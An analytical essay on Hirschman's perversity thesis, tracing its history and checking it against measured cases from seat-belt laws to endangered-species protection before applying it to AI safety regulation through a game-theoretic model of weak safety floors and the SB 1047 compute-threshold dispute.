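# Hirschman's perversity thesis and the claim that AI safety rules make AI less safe

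## What Hirschman argued, and what his critics answered

The perversity thesis is the argument that a reform will worsen the very condition its supporters want to improve. On this view, a minimum wage leaves low-paid workers poorer, and relief for the poor creates more poverty. The economist Albert O. Hirschman named the argument in the late 1980s, and in his book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) he treated it as the first of three stock objections to reform. He thought reforms backfire in this way far less often than people claim. Some opponents of AI safety laws, and of proposals to halt the training of more capable models, now argue that these measures would make AI more dangerous. Hirschman did not have AI in mind, and his work cannot show whether those opponents are right, but he thought at length about when such claims deserve belief.

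Hirschman had seen political disaster firsthand before he took up the subject. Born in Berlin in 1915, he left Germany as Hitler took power, fought in the Spanish civil war, and helped run a network in wartime France that got more than two thousand refugees out, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounted in The New York Review of Books in 2013. After the war he worked on the Marshall Plan, spent four years in Colombia as an economic adviser, and taught at Yale, Columbia and Harvard before moving to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

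The occasion for the book was the attack on the welfare state under Ronald Reagan. In 1985 the Ford Foundation brought together a group to advise on American social policy, and the sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf opened its discussions by recalling a 1949 lecture by T. H. Marshall, an English sociologist. Marshall had described citizenship as growing in three stages, roughly one to a century: civil rights such as free speech and equal justice in the eighteenth, the vote in the nineteenth, and social rights to education, health and economic security in the twentieth. Dahrendorf thought Marshall had been too hopeful about the last stage. Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a lecture that previewed the book, went further: all three advances had met a fierce intellectual counterattack, and he proposed to study the arguments the attackers used. He was no neutral observer.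 He later called the book a "tract" against neo-conservative policy and admitted to having written most of it in a "combative mood", remarks that his friend and interpreter Luca Meldolesi (2020) quotes in *¡Finalmente, un manifiesto!*

### The three theses

Hirschman began from the fact that most people since the Enlightenment have thought well of progress, so an opponent of a reform gains little by attacking its aim and does better to endorse the aim and dispute the result. He found three common ways of doing this. The perversity thesis is that the reform will move society in the wrong direction. The futility thesis is that it will change nothing important, because society's deeper structure will stay the same. The jeopardy thesis is that the reform, even if attractive in itself, will endanger something else people value, such as liberty or an earlier reform. Sunstein, in *The rhetoric of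 reaction redux* (2022), includes slippery-slope arguments in this third category.

Critics have made all three arguments against the welfare state. Charles Murray, an American political scientist, argued in 1984 that public assistance traps the poor in poverty. Others have said that the money goes to the middle class, including the officials who administer it, so the poor are no better off. Still others have warned that a state large enough to run such programmes will erode individual freedom and democratic government.

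Murray's argument is hard to reconcile with the one about the middle class, because assistance can only tempt people out of work if it reaches them, whereas under the futility argument it goes to somebody else. Hirschman observed that the two arguments therefore tend to come from different critics. A reviewer for the conservative magazine Chronicles replied that a welfare system may spend heavily on administrators, miss the worst off, and still distort the decisions of the people it does reach. That is a fair description of a programme with several effects, but the two theses are still incompatible as claims about its overall effect, because poverty cannot be both higher than it would have been without the programme and about the same.

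A perversity claim is also much stronger than the claim that a reform has drawbacks. Most policies cost money and fall somewhat short of their goals. For a true reversal, Hirschman wrote, the damage must occur "along the very dimension where there was supposed to be improvement". The label therefore depends on how one states the aim, a problem Aaron Haspel raised on his blog, God of the Machine, in *Jeopardy, Perversity, Futility* (2006). Suppose a critic of gun control says that it will lead robbers to shoot more homeowners. This is a perversity argument if the law is meant to reduce crime, but a jeopardy argument if it is meant to reduce gun accidents at home. If the law is meant to protect homeowners in general, and the extra shootings merely cancel out the accidents avoided, it is a futility argument. Haspel offered this as a criticism of Hirschman's scheme, and it does show that the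 three categories are less separate than they look. It also shows that judging whether a law has backfired requires first stating what the law was for and how to measure it.

### Two centuries of the same argument

Hirschman followed the perversity thesis through the opposition to each of Marshall's three advances, beginning with the French Revolution. In 1790, before the Terror, the British politician and writer Edmund Burke predicted that the Revolution would end in an "ignoble oligarchy" and exclaimed, "Massacre, torture, hanging! These are your rights of men!" Hirschman traced Burke's argument to the Scottish Enlightenment. Adam Smith had shown how self-interested people could produce a public benefit that none of them intended. Burke kept the idea of unintended results, but in his version people striving for the public good produced a calamity.

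Joseph de Maistre, a Savoyard royalist writing in 1797, attributed the process to God. He reasoned that if a counter-revolution had succeeded early, the courts would probably have punished only a few great criminals. In his view, Providence therefore let the Revolution continue so that far more of the guilty would "fall under the blows of their own accomplices". After Napoleon's fall, the German writer Adam Müller generalized the observation into a law of history that man acting without religion cannot break his chains without sinking into deeper slavery.

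Burke's forecast about the French Revolution is the founding example of the perversity thesis, but it fits Hirschman's purpose awkwardly. In *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, the political theorist John Dunn (1991) objected that Burke mainly argued that rebuilding the whole state on democratic lines would destroy civil rights the French already had, which in Hirschman's own terms is jeopardy. David Gordon, in the Mises Review's *Tea for One* (1996), went further, saying Burke thought the revolutionaries' goals were destructive from the start and believed they had achieved them. The passages Hirschman quotes do partly support him, since they predict an oligarchy, the opposite of the equality the revolutionaries promised. But Dunn also points out that Burke turned out to be right in the short term, which matters more for judging such arguments in general than whether Hirschman classified Burke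 correctly.

The second wave came with the spread of the vote. Gustave Le Bon, a French writer on psychology whose book on crowds was a best-seller after 1895, argued that people who are rational alone become irrational and easily led in a crowd, and that universal suffrage gives crowds power. In his account, parliaments then spend more and more under pressure from sectional interests and keep passing laws under "the illusion that equality and liberty will be better safeguarded thereby", until officials rule in place of citizens. Le Bon drew on the English philosopher Herbert Spencer, who had written in 1884 that ignorant legislators "continually increased human suffering in their endeavours to mitigate it". Hirschman called Spencer's formula extravagantly general.

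Hirschman also suggested that, with hindsight, one could argue that the contempt these writers had long expressed for voters and parliaments helped democracy to destroy itself in Italy and Germany between the wars. If so, those who predicted democracy's failure contributed to it, and a reversal that follows a prediction does not prove that the predicted mechanism caused it.

The mechanism is clearest in the third case, relief for the poor. Economists start from a self-regulating market and trace how people respond when government interferes. If government caps the price of bread, bakers' flour goes to other uses and some loaves reach the black market, so the average price may rise. If it pays people who lack work, some will stop looking for it. English critics of the Poor Laws made this argument for more than a century. The novelist Edward Bulwer-Lytton wrote in 1833 that the laws, "formed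 to relieve the distressed, have been the arch-creator of distress".

Parliament acted on the argument. An act of 1795 had supplemented low wages, especially on farms. The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 replaced that system with the workhouse, which its designers made harsh enough to deter anyone who could avoid it. They separated families, made inmates wear special clothing and cut them off from the poor outside. Riots followed, Charles Dickens published *Oliver Twist*, and officials in the north of England never fully applied the law. Hirschman thought the experience discredited the argument for generations and showed that a government can do great harm while guarding against a perverse effect.

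The argument returned in the United States in 1971 in more technical terms. Jay Forrester, who built computer simulations of social systems, reported that programmes sometimes cause "exactly the reverse of desired results". The sociologist Nathan Glazer offered a simpler explanation, that when the state takes over work once done by families, churches and neighbours, it weakens them further and distress grows. Murray later wrote, "We tried to provide more for the poor and produced more poor instead", a claim much like Bulwer-Lytton's.

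### Why real reversals should be rarer

Hirschman expressly declined to argue over whether Burke, Le Bon or Murray was right. His survey supports only the first of his two propositions, that reactionary writers habitually invoke the perverse effect. The second, that the effect is "unlikely to exist 'in nature' to anything like the extent that is claimed", needed separate reasons, and he gave four rather brief ones.

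Hirschman argued that unintended consequences can be welcome. The standard example is Adam Smith's merchants, who benefit the public while pursuing their own profit. People overlook such cases because they create no problem to solve. He also argued that many policies have few unintended consequences. Hardly anyone will blind themselves to qualify for a disability payment, though critics of social insurance dwell on the temptation to live off benefits.

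The third reason is that people's reactions to a reform usually cancel only part of its benefit. When a government devalues its currency to improve its trade balance, prices rise at home, which undoes some of the gain but seldom all of it. Hirschman said the same of seat belts and careless driving. The offset is the share of a reform's direct benefit that people's reactions cancel. If a measure would save 100 lives with no change in behaviour, but changed behaviour causes 40 deaths, the offset is 40% and the measure still saves 60 lives. A reform is futile if the offset is 100%, and perverse only if it is higher. A critic who shows that people will react in ways that reduce the benefit has shown only that the offset is above zero, not that it is above 100%.

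Hirschman returned to this gap in a later essay for The American Prospect. American reformers had proposed withholding child support automatically from the wages of absent fathers, and the economist Robert Reischauer circulated a memorandum that tried to list every way the plan might go wrong. Fathers might press for abortions, take jobs off the books, or move to another state under a new identity. Hirschman took the exercise seriously, but remarked that imagining such reactions gives very little indication of how many people will have them. He also thought the search for them should stop once it is no longer worthwhile.

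Hirschman's fourth and most important reason is that governments learn. They try a measure, see what goes wrong and adjust it, so tendencies toward perversity "stand a good chance of being detected and corrected". He limited this to cases where "policy-making is a repetitive, incremental activity". But repetition is not enough. The harm must also appear soon enough, people must be able to trace it to the policy, and there must still be time to change course. A wage subsidy meets these conditions fairly well. The French Revolution met hardly any of them, which may be why the pessimist did best in this case, the earliest of Hirschman's examples. The argument from learning offers no reassurance about a measure that a government adopts only once, or one whose damage appears late and cannot be undone. In the later essay, Hirschman added that reformers cannot foresee the remedies they will devise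 any better than the troubles they will meet, which is a reason for optimism only if there is time for a remedy.

The four reasons are an experienced economist's judgments about what is plausible, not findings from a count of reforms. The closest the lecture comes to a test is a case from Hirschman's years in Latin America. In 1936 Colombia passed a land reform, Law 200, to turn tenants into owners. According to most local accounts it did the reverse, because landlords who feared the law evicted their tenants, leaving them landless labourers. Hirschman grew suspicious because historians, journalists and politicians, radicals as well as conservatives, all repeated this story so automatically. He checked the historical record and published the results in *Journeys toward Progress* (1963), concluding that people had unjustly defamed the law and that it had several useful accomplishments.

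The case shows how a story of perversity can become common knowledge with little evidence behind it. It shows less about whether the story was false, because a law can do some good and still leave the average tenant worse off. To settle that, we would need to estimate how tenants would have fared without the law. It is also a single case, which Hirschman picked because the story looked suspicious.

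### What repetition can prove

Critics replied at once that an old argument may be a good one. The historian Jerry Z. Muller accused Hirschman of using rhetoric himself in "Albert Hirschman's Rhetoric of Recrimination", a 1991 article for *The Public Interest*. The following year the French sociologist Raymond Boudon asked in the journal *Le Débat* whether rhetoric is reactionary. Boudon was a formidable opponent because he had written a broad survey of perverse effects in 1977, which Hirschman had cited. Hirschman answered him in the same issue, under a title that called the intransigent argument an *idée reçue*, a commonplace that people repeat without examining it. He drew on that answer for *The Rhetoric of Reaction: Two Years Later* (1993).

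There Hirschman conceded the central point. In a passage that Gordon quotes, he wrote that finding one of his three arguments in critics' attacks on a reform "by no means constitutes in and of itself a refutation". Gordon professed amazement that such an eminent scholar had needed critics to tell him so.

After the concession, Hirschman's argument still supports what he called, in a phrase Dunn picks out, "a general suspicion of the overuse" of certain arguments. Suspicion is the right response, because if people would say that a reform will backfire whether or not it were true, their saying so is poor evidence either way. The listener needs better evidence about the particular reform. Anyone who dismisses an objection merely by naming it as the perversity thesis makes the mistake that Hirschman disowned.

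Gordon's second objection is the better one. He argued that unless critics are willing to attack a reform's aims, nearly all they can say is that it will not achieve them or will damage something else. If so, the three theses recur because critics have few other arguments, and their frequency doesn't reveal a special reactionary habit of mind. Hirschman had half admitted this in a footnote to the lecture, where he said that groups out of power use the same arguments against whatever the government of the day is doing. But critics can also make milder claims, such as that a reform will cost too much or deliver half of what its supporters promise. Hirschman complained that so many of them pass over those modest and often defensible claims for the most extreme one.

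Hirschman's definition made the extreme version of the perversity thesis easier to attack. In the book's wording, which the blog Memex reprints in *Reactionary rhetoric*, the thesis is that "any purposive action" to improve society only makes matters worse. Maistre and Müller came close to believing that, but an economist who objects to one clause of one bill does not, and doubts about the universal claim hardly weaken that particular objection. Opinion on the book has stayed mixed. The political scientist Jennifer Hochschild (2018) titled her reassessment *How History Has Proven Albert Hirschman's Insight to Be Essential but Also Wrong*.

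### The reformers' stock arguments

When Hirschman had written about three-quarters of the book, he noticed that the jeopardy thesis had a progressive counterpart. Conservatives say that a new reform will wreck an old one, while progressives say just as mechanically that the two will strengthen each other. He looked for more such pairs, found them, and added a chapter he had not planned. By then he wanted to call the book *The Rhetorics of Intransigence*. Meldolesi reports that the publisher refused, saying most Americans would not know the word "intransigence", but that the Italian, Brazilian and Mexican editions used it.

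The counterpart to futility is the claim that history is on the reformer's side, so resistance is pointless. Perversity's counterpart is the "imminent danger" argument, which holds that society must adopt the reform at once, whatever its side effects, to avert disaster. In The American Prospect, Hirschman called this argument a form of blackmail and judged it the easiest of the three for reformers to give up. Western progressives had used the threat of revolution since 1917 to win support for social programmes at home, and after 1945 they used the fear of losing poor countries to the Soviet Union to win support for foreign aid. He advised them to argue that their policies were right and just instead of invoking imaginary catastrophes.

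That advice reflects when Hirschman was writing, just after the Soviet collapse, when the particular catastrophe reformers had been invoking was no longer a threat. The reviewer for Chronicles pointed out that the danger is sometimes real, as when Chiang Kai-shek failed to carry out land reform in mainland China and ended up in exile on Taiwan. Warnings of disaster and warnings of backfire are both forecasts, and a history of false alarms is equally limited evidence against either.

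Hirschman wrote in the book that both acting and failing to act carry risks, and that people should look for the risks of each, assess them, and guard against them as far as they can. They will never know the consequences of either course for certain, and he reminded alarmists on both sides of a French saying that the worst is not always sure to happen. By this standard, a critic needs more than a plausible story about how a law might go wrong. A perverse effect is an outcome worse than the one that would have occurred without the reform, so the critic also has to say what would happen without the law.

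## When reforms really do backfire: the measured record

Researchers can sometimes observe something close to what would have happened without a reform, because one state passed a law years before its neighbour or because a scheme ran in some weeks and not in others. In such cases they can check a claim of perversity against data. It helps to break the claim into four questions:

1. Is the outcome that gets worse the one the reform aimed to improve?
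2. Can the critic name a mechanism, meaning who will act differently because of the reform, and how?
3. Is the offset above 100%, so that people's reactions destroy more than the whole direct benefit?
4. Would anyone notice the reversal and correct it in time?

Naming a mechanism by which a reform could backfire is usually easy, but establishing how much of the reform's benefit it offsets is much harder. The question about correction comes from Hirschman's point that governments learn, and the answer affects how much a real reversal matters.

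### Seat belts

Suppose that seat belts cut deaths per crash by 40%, but that belted drivers feel safer and take more risks. If 100 people a year died before, 60 would now die in the same number of crashes. Crashes would have to rise by more than two-thirds (1/0.6 ≈ 1.67) before deaths exceeded 100. A 20% rise would result in 72 deaths, offsetting only 30% of the 40 lives saved.

The 40% is realistic. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) cites a survey of laboratory evidence that put the figure at 40 to 50% for people in the front seats. The rise in crashes needed to cancel the benefit is somewhat smaller once we count pedestrians and cyclists, whom belts don't protect from the extra crashes. It is 54% if seven people die inside cars for every one outside, roughly the American ratio in the 1980s and 1990s.

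In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the American car safety rules of the 1960s, which required seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. He found that the rules had saved no lives overall, an offset of about 100%. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did, as the economist David Henderson recounts in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Peltzman tentatively suggested that drivers in safer cars drove more "intensely". Sunstein, in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, rightly classes this as a finding of futility, and the common claim that seat belt laws increase total deaths goes further than Peltzman did.

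Henderson, who heard Peltzman present the work, objected at the time that driving faster is itself a benefit because it saves time. But Peltzman was asking whether the rules had met their goal, not whether they were worth having. He has since criticised his own statistics. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview with Chris Strong, he called the study "a primitive piece of work" that he would tell an undergraduate to redo. He still holds that every regulation provokes some offsetting behaviour, and says the open question is how much. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also found offsetting behaviour, but concluded that the direct effect of the safety devices appeared to far outweigh it.

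Peltzman had studied rules about what carmakers must install. American states later began requiring people to wear seat belts, starting with New York in December 1984, and because they did so at different times, researchers had a better comparison. Cohen and Einav followed every state from 1983 to 1997. To detect careless driving, they looked at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A driver's belt cannot save these people, so if belts encourage recklessness, deaths among them should rise. Cohen and Einav found no statistically significant increase. With a cruder method, they could reproduce the increase that some earlier studies had reported. They suggested that this result is misleading because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts do no harm.

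In one version of Cohen and Einav's analysis, however, laws in some states that let police stop a driver merely for not wearing a belt were associated with about 9% more deaths outside cars. The increase disappeared in another version, and they could not explain it. Even if the increase were real, it would offset only about a fifth of the lives saved inside cars, where the same laws cut deaths by about 6%. About 5,000 people a year died outside cars and 35,000 inside, so applying these laws nationally would mean some 440 extra deaths outside cars and 2,100 fewer inside.

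Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 2019 and found that these stricter laws reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9%. A few of their alternative calculations showed more deaths outside cars, but their main ones did not. People who claim that belt laws backfire propose a plausible mechanism and look at the right outcome, but they overestimate how much that mechanism offsets the laws' benefit.

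### Road signs, licence plates and woodpeckers

The clearest reversal comes from Texas, which tried to make drivers more careful by displaying the number of road deaths on electronic highway signs during certain weeks. In *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?*, Hall and Madsen (2022) compared crashes on the roads past the signs in weeks with and without the campaign. They estimated that displaying a death count raised crashes by 4.5% over the next ten kilometres, causing about 2,600 extra crashes and 16 extra deaths a year.

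Hall and Madsen think the messages distracted drivers when they needed to watch the road. Several details fit this explanation. Messages with higher death counts did more harm, the effect was worse on complicated stretches of road and faded with distance from the sign, and the extra crashes involved multiple vehicles. Texas could easily end the harm by dropping the messages, because the effect did not outlast them. But drivers had not grown used to the messages even after years of seeing them, and a 4.5% rise in crashes is hard to notice without a statistical study, so the harm could go on for a long time.

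Mexico City's driving ban has a similar reputation, on more mixed evidence. In 1989 the city began barring most cars from the road one weekday a week, based on the last digit of the licence plate. The ban applied to about 460,000 vehicles a day. *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City* (Davis, 2008) found no evidence in air-monitoring data that any pollutant had fallen, while the number of vehicles in the city grew. A household with two cars could drive every day if their plates were banned on different days. According to a summary of the research in Resources' *Driving Restriction and Air Quality in Mexico City*, most of the additional cars were used ones from other parts of the country, which tended to pollute more. Other people took taxis, which were among the dirtiest vehicles on the road.

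The scheme did not change weekday pollution, so on those days it was futile, and it cost drivers over $300 million a year. Pollution at weekends and late at night, when the ban did not apply, rose relative to weekdays. That hints at a perverse effect on the city's air overall, but Davis's main conclusion was only that the air did not improve.

Gallego, Montero and Salas (2013), in *The effect of transport policies on car use*, used hourly carbon monoxide readings and found that households at first responded as the city had hoped, then acquired more cars within eleven months. Officials who checked after a few months could have concluded that the policy worked. The later evidence did not lead the city to drop the ban, which it extended to Saturdays in 2008, expecting to cut pollution by about 15%. Quartz's *Cities are prohibiting cars to clean up the air* reported on a later study that found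 little sign of improvement. Hirschman expected governments to correct this kind of repeated, adjustable policy, and monitoring stations were recording the results every hour.

Endangered-species protection in the United States produced a larger perverse incentive. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 prohibits damage to a listed animal's habitat, but only where the animal already lives. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, and providing for a single colony could cost a landowner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber. An owner whose pines are approaching that age can avoid the restriction by felling them before a bird arrives. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether owners did this, using data on 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 to 1990. The chance that an owner would fell a plot was about 44% where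 few woodpeckers lived nearby and about 51% where many did. Owners also cut their trees younger where there were many woodpeckers. Lueck and Michael estimated that owners had felled 5,000 to 15,000 extra acres, enough in ideal conditions for 25 to 76 colonies.

That is good evidence for the mechanism, but it does not show that the Act harmed the woodpecker overall. The Act also stopped owners from felling trees where woodpeckers already lived, and Lueck and Michael could not estimate how many of those trees would have been felled without it. A rough calculation shows how much the net effect depends on that number. In the Sandhills, where the birds were most numerous, the estimated loss was 21 to 67 potential colonies, and private land had 84 actual colonies in the early 1980s. If owners would have destroyed the habitat of all 84 without the Act, the loss was 25% to 80% of what the Act saved,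 and the Act helped. If they would have destroyed half, the loss was 50% to 160% of what it saved, and the Act may have left the woodpecker worse off.

Adler (2008), in *Anti-Conservation Incentives*, cited this study and stated flatly that the Act "is endangering species", a stronger claim than the data support. List, Margolis and Osgood (2006), in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, found that landowners reacted similarly, bringing development forward by about a year. Again, this shows that owners reacted, but not how the species would have fared without the law.

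Federal officials eventually weakened the incentive to cut trees early while leaving the Act in place. In 1992 they drafted guidance that halved the acreage an owner had to protect for each colony, and in 1995 they began promising owners who looked after a base population of birds that they would face no further restrictions. These changes could not quickly replace the lost trees, because the woodpecker prefers to nest in pines more than 70 years old.

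### When the remedy is a stronger rule

A reform that has been shown to backfire should not automatically be repealed. Many American employers enrol workers in a pension plan automatically and let them opt out. The legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes argued in 2014 that this has often reduced total saving, as Sunstein reports. The default contribution was commonly 3% of pay, and people who would have chosen a higher rate on their own stayed at it.

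Suppose that 60 out of 100 equally paid workers would have joined a pension plan on their own and saved 6% of their pay. Automatic enrolment brings in 90, but all of them stay at the default rate of 3%. Participation is up by half, but total saving is down by a quarter. An employer who looks only at participation will consider this a success, although the plan's purpose is presumably to get people to save.

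Bubb and Pildes, who identified the perverse effect, concluded that government should do more and require people to save. Sunstein has long advocated what he calls nudges, measures that steer people while leaving them free to choose. He answers such objections by proposing to "nudge better", which here would presumably mean a higher default. Either way, the perverse effect counts against a weak version of the policy.

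### Britain's red flags

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026), a law review article that draws lessons for AI regulation, presents Britain's Red Flag Acts as regulation that caused unintended harm. The best-known, the Locomotive Act of 1865, required someone carrying a red flag to walk at least sixty yards ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle, and limited speeds to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament wrote it for steam engines of twelve to fourteen tons, which frightened horses and had already killed people, but it also applied to the much lighter motor cars of the 1880s and 1890s. In 1896, Parliament dropped the flag requirement and raised the limit to fourteen miles an hour.

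The law was plainly out of date by then. The alleged harm is that Britain lost its early lead in motor manufacturing to France, Germany and the United States, though Lindsey says in a footnote that proving even this is beyond the article's scope. Lindsey does not argue that the law made the roads more dangerous. Since its stated aim was road safety, the charge is one of jeopardy or excessive cost. To make it a perversity claim, a critic would have to show, for example, that the law delayed better brakes and lights for so long that more people died on the roads than would have died without it.

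One member of Parliament, a Mr Ayrton, did make a perversity argument in the 1865 debate. He said that the slower the engines travelled, the more they would obstruct other traffic, and that ten miles an hour might be better for London than two. If the law was meant to keep traffic moving, he gave a sensible account of how it could do the opposite. Carriage operators and railway companies had also lobbied for the law, and anyone who wanted to hold back a competitor would have intended the damage to motoring.

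### What testing can settle

Sunstein concluded in 2022 that evidence sometimes supports claims of perversity, futility and jeopardy, but that such claims are "often evidence-free speculations". He accepts that some nudges backfire, citing the Texas study, but considers such cases rare. He recommends testing reforms to learn which ones work and when. That is sound advice, but the published studies can't be used to estimate how often reforms in general backfire, because researchers choose what to study partly based on where they suspect trouble.

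Testing whether a reform backfired also requires a comparison. Cohen and Einav could compare fifty states, and Hall and Madsen could compare weeks with messages to weeks without them. Sunstein, discussing whether modest reforms crowd out ambitious ones, remarks that "history is run only once". A law on a new technology often faces the same difficulty. If it governs a few companies whose products reach the whole world, there is no similar place without the law to compare. If it aims to prevent a disaster that has never happened, there may be no deaths to count with or without it.

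A record of mistakes that governments could correct also cannot show how to treat one that they could not. Texas can switch off its messages, but nobody can restore an extinct species. Researchers can still test parts of a mechanism early, as Lueck and Michael did when they measured felling instead of waiting to count woodpeckers. But their evidence did not settle whether the Act had helped the bird, and early evidence about how companies react to an AI safety law might not settle whether the law made AI safer.

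## AI safety laws said to reduce safety: a formal model and disputed thresholds

Even when there is little to measure, researchers can model how self-interested companies would respond to a rule. The most careful perversity argument about AI law uses this method. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a safety rule that leaves AI products less safe than having no rule. The paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, points to a stronger rule that covers more companies as the remedy, so it is not an argument against regulation.

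### How a weak rule lowers safety

Laufer and colleagues set up a game, in the economist's sense of a situation where each player's best choice depends on what the others do. A general-purpose developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, builds an AI model. A specialist adapts it for a particular business, for example to summarise doctors' notes. Customers pay more for a product that is safer or performs better. Each company wants the largest profit for itself and pays for its own improvements, which become more expensive the further it goes. The regulator has no goals in the game and only sets the rule. Play goes as follows:

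1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The developer decides how much to invest in safety and performance, or stays out of the market.
3. The specialist sees what the developer has done and adds its own investment, or walks away.
4. The product goes on sale, and the two companies share the revenue.

The developer moves first, so it can anticipate the specialist's response. With no rule, a developer that skimps on safety gets a less safe product and earns less. Once the law requires the specialist to meet the safety floor, the developer can skimp and leave the specialist to make up the difference, which the specialist will do as long as selling the product is still profitable.

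The simplest version, which Laufer and colleagues presented in their first draft, leaves performance out. Let β₀ be the safety level the developer reaches, β₁ the final level after the specialist's work, and δ the developer's share of the revenue. With prices and costs set to one, the profits are:

- Developer: δβ₁ − β₀²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

Suppose the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally. With no rule, each company adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5. Now the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the specialist alone, just below the level the product already reaches. The developer now does best by investing nothing. The specialist has to bring the product up to 0.49 by itself, and it stops there because going further would cost more than it earned. The product is slightly less safe, the developer's profit is up by about 30%, and the specialist's profit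 has almost disappeared.

| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Floor of 0.49 on specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Floor of 0.6 on specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Floors of 0.5 on developer and 1 on specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The same formulas show which floors reduce safety. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by carrying on as before. Just above 0.375, the developer stops investing and safety drops by a quarter. The loss shrinks as the floor rises and disappears at 0.5. A floor of 0.6 on the specialist alone makes the product safer but takes all of the specialist's profit.

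In general, if θ is the floor on the specialist, the rule backfires exactly when

θ < β₁ᴬ and U(θ) > Uᴬ

where β₁ᴬ is the safety the product would reach without regulation, Uᴬ is the developer's profit in that case, and U(θ) is its profit if it does the least that will still get the specialist to comply. In words, the floor must be lower than what the companies would have achieved anyway, and the developer must gain by cutting back. Laufer and colleagues proved that some such floor exists however the companies split the revenue, unless one of them takes everything. They later extended the proof to products with both safety and performance, provided that both companies would invest in both without a rule. Letting the companies renegotiate their shares once they know the rule does not remove the effect.

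The result sounds less strange given that a floor below the level the companies already reach has no direct benefit. Any cut in effort they make in response is therefore a net loss.

Laufer and colleagues also illustrate the game with three specialists, in healthcare, law and finance, who all face the same safety floor. In the first draft's example, two of the three products become less safe, and total safety falls. The revised version of June 2025 uses a different example, in which all three become less safe. A floor on the developer alone makes every product slightly safer. Floors on both the developer and the specialists keep that gain and also make the least safe product safer.

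Regulating both levels can also benefit the companies. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and each company earns a third more than with no rule. Without a rule, both do too little safety work, because each pays the full cost of its own work and receives only half of the revenue it brings in. They couldn't rely on a promise to do more unless the law made it binding, because the specialist moves last and would profit by breaking it. A rule on both levels can still reduce safety if it is weak and falls mainly on the specialist, but a rule on the developer alone never does in this game.

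### What the game assumes

Laufer wrote in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model "is not a measure of any existing law". It isolates one mechanism and leaves out rival developers who might win customers by being safer. It also treats safety as a single number and assumes that a company that falls below the safety floor is always penalized.

The game also treats the two companies' safety work as interchangeable, so the specialist can supply whatever the developer leaves out. But in Laufer's own medical example, a company that makes software for doctors cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the underlying model. This could make the real effect smaller or larger. If the specialist cannot comply without the developer's help, the developer has to keep investing to have anything to sell. But if the regulator cannot see those weaknesses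 either, the specialist may appear to comply while the product gets worse by more than the game predicts.

For severe risks, the most important assumption is that customers pay for safety. If they don't, the companies invest nothing in it without a rule, so no floor can reduce their investment. A hospital will pay for software that doesn't garble its notes, but it has much less reason to pay for protection against a model helping a stranger make a weapon, because the harm would fall mostly on other people. The game therefore predicts that a floor will backfire mainly for the kinds of safety the market already supplies.

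Models with different players need not have this result. Laufer and colleagues mention an older model by the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, in which a single firm responds to product liability and has nobody to shift the burden to. In that model, liability does not necessarily hamper innovation. The informal essay *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (MichaelDickens, 2026) describes ways weak rules might reduce the risk of human extinction, along with their drawbacks. By "weak" Dickens means easier to pass than an international ban on superintelligent AI. Such a rule could still require more than companies already do, in which case the condition for backfiring would not hold.

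### SB 1047 and the models below the line

The best-known dispute over an AI safety law concerned a rule on developers, the kind that never backfires in the game. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, submit to audits and be able to shut a model down. At first it would have covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations, or individual arithmetic steps. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing in part that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

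There are two ways to read that. The milder reading is that the law would not have covered some dangerous models, which would have stayed as dangerous as before. If it had missed every model that mattered, the law would have been futile. The stronger reading is that people would have relaxed because the law existed, and the total danger would have increased. The phrase "false sense of security" hints at this, but a critic making the argument has to say who would relax and what they would stop doing. Perhaps legislators would have put off a better law, or customers would have stopped checking the models they bought.

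A law with a gap in coverage can still reduce total risk, but the wider the gap, the smaller the rise in uncovered risk needed to cancel the benefit. Suppose, hypothetically, that large models account for 60 units of risk and smaller ones for 40, and that the law halves the risk from the large models. The total falls from 100 to 70. To cancel that benefit, complacency would have to raise the risk from smaller models by three-quarters, from 40 to 70. If the law instead halved the risk from models that account for only 10 of the 100 units, it would remove 5 units, and a rise of about 6% in the other 90 would cancel the benefit.

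*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and so has the actual figures, which outsiders had usually guessed too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, states that these figures include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. SB 1047 might therefore have covered the strongest models and missed many capable ones just behind them.

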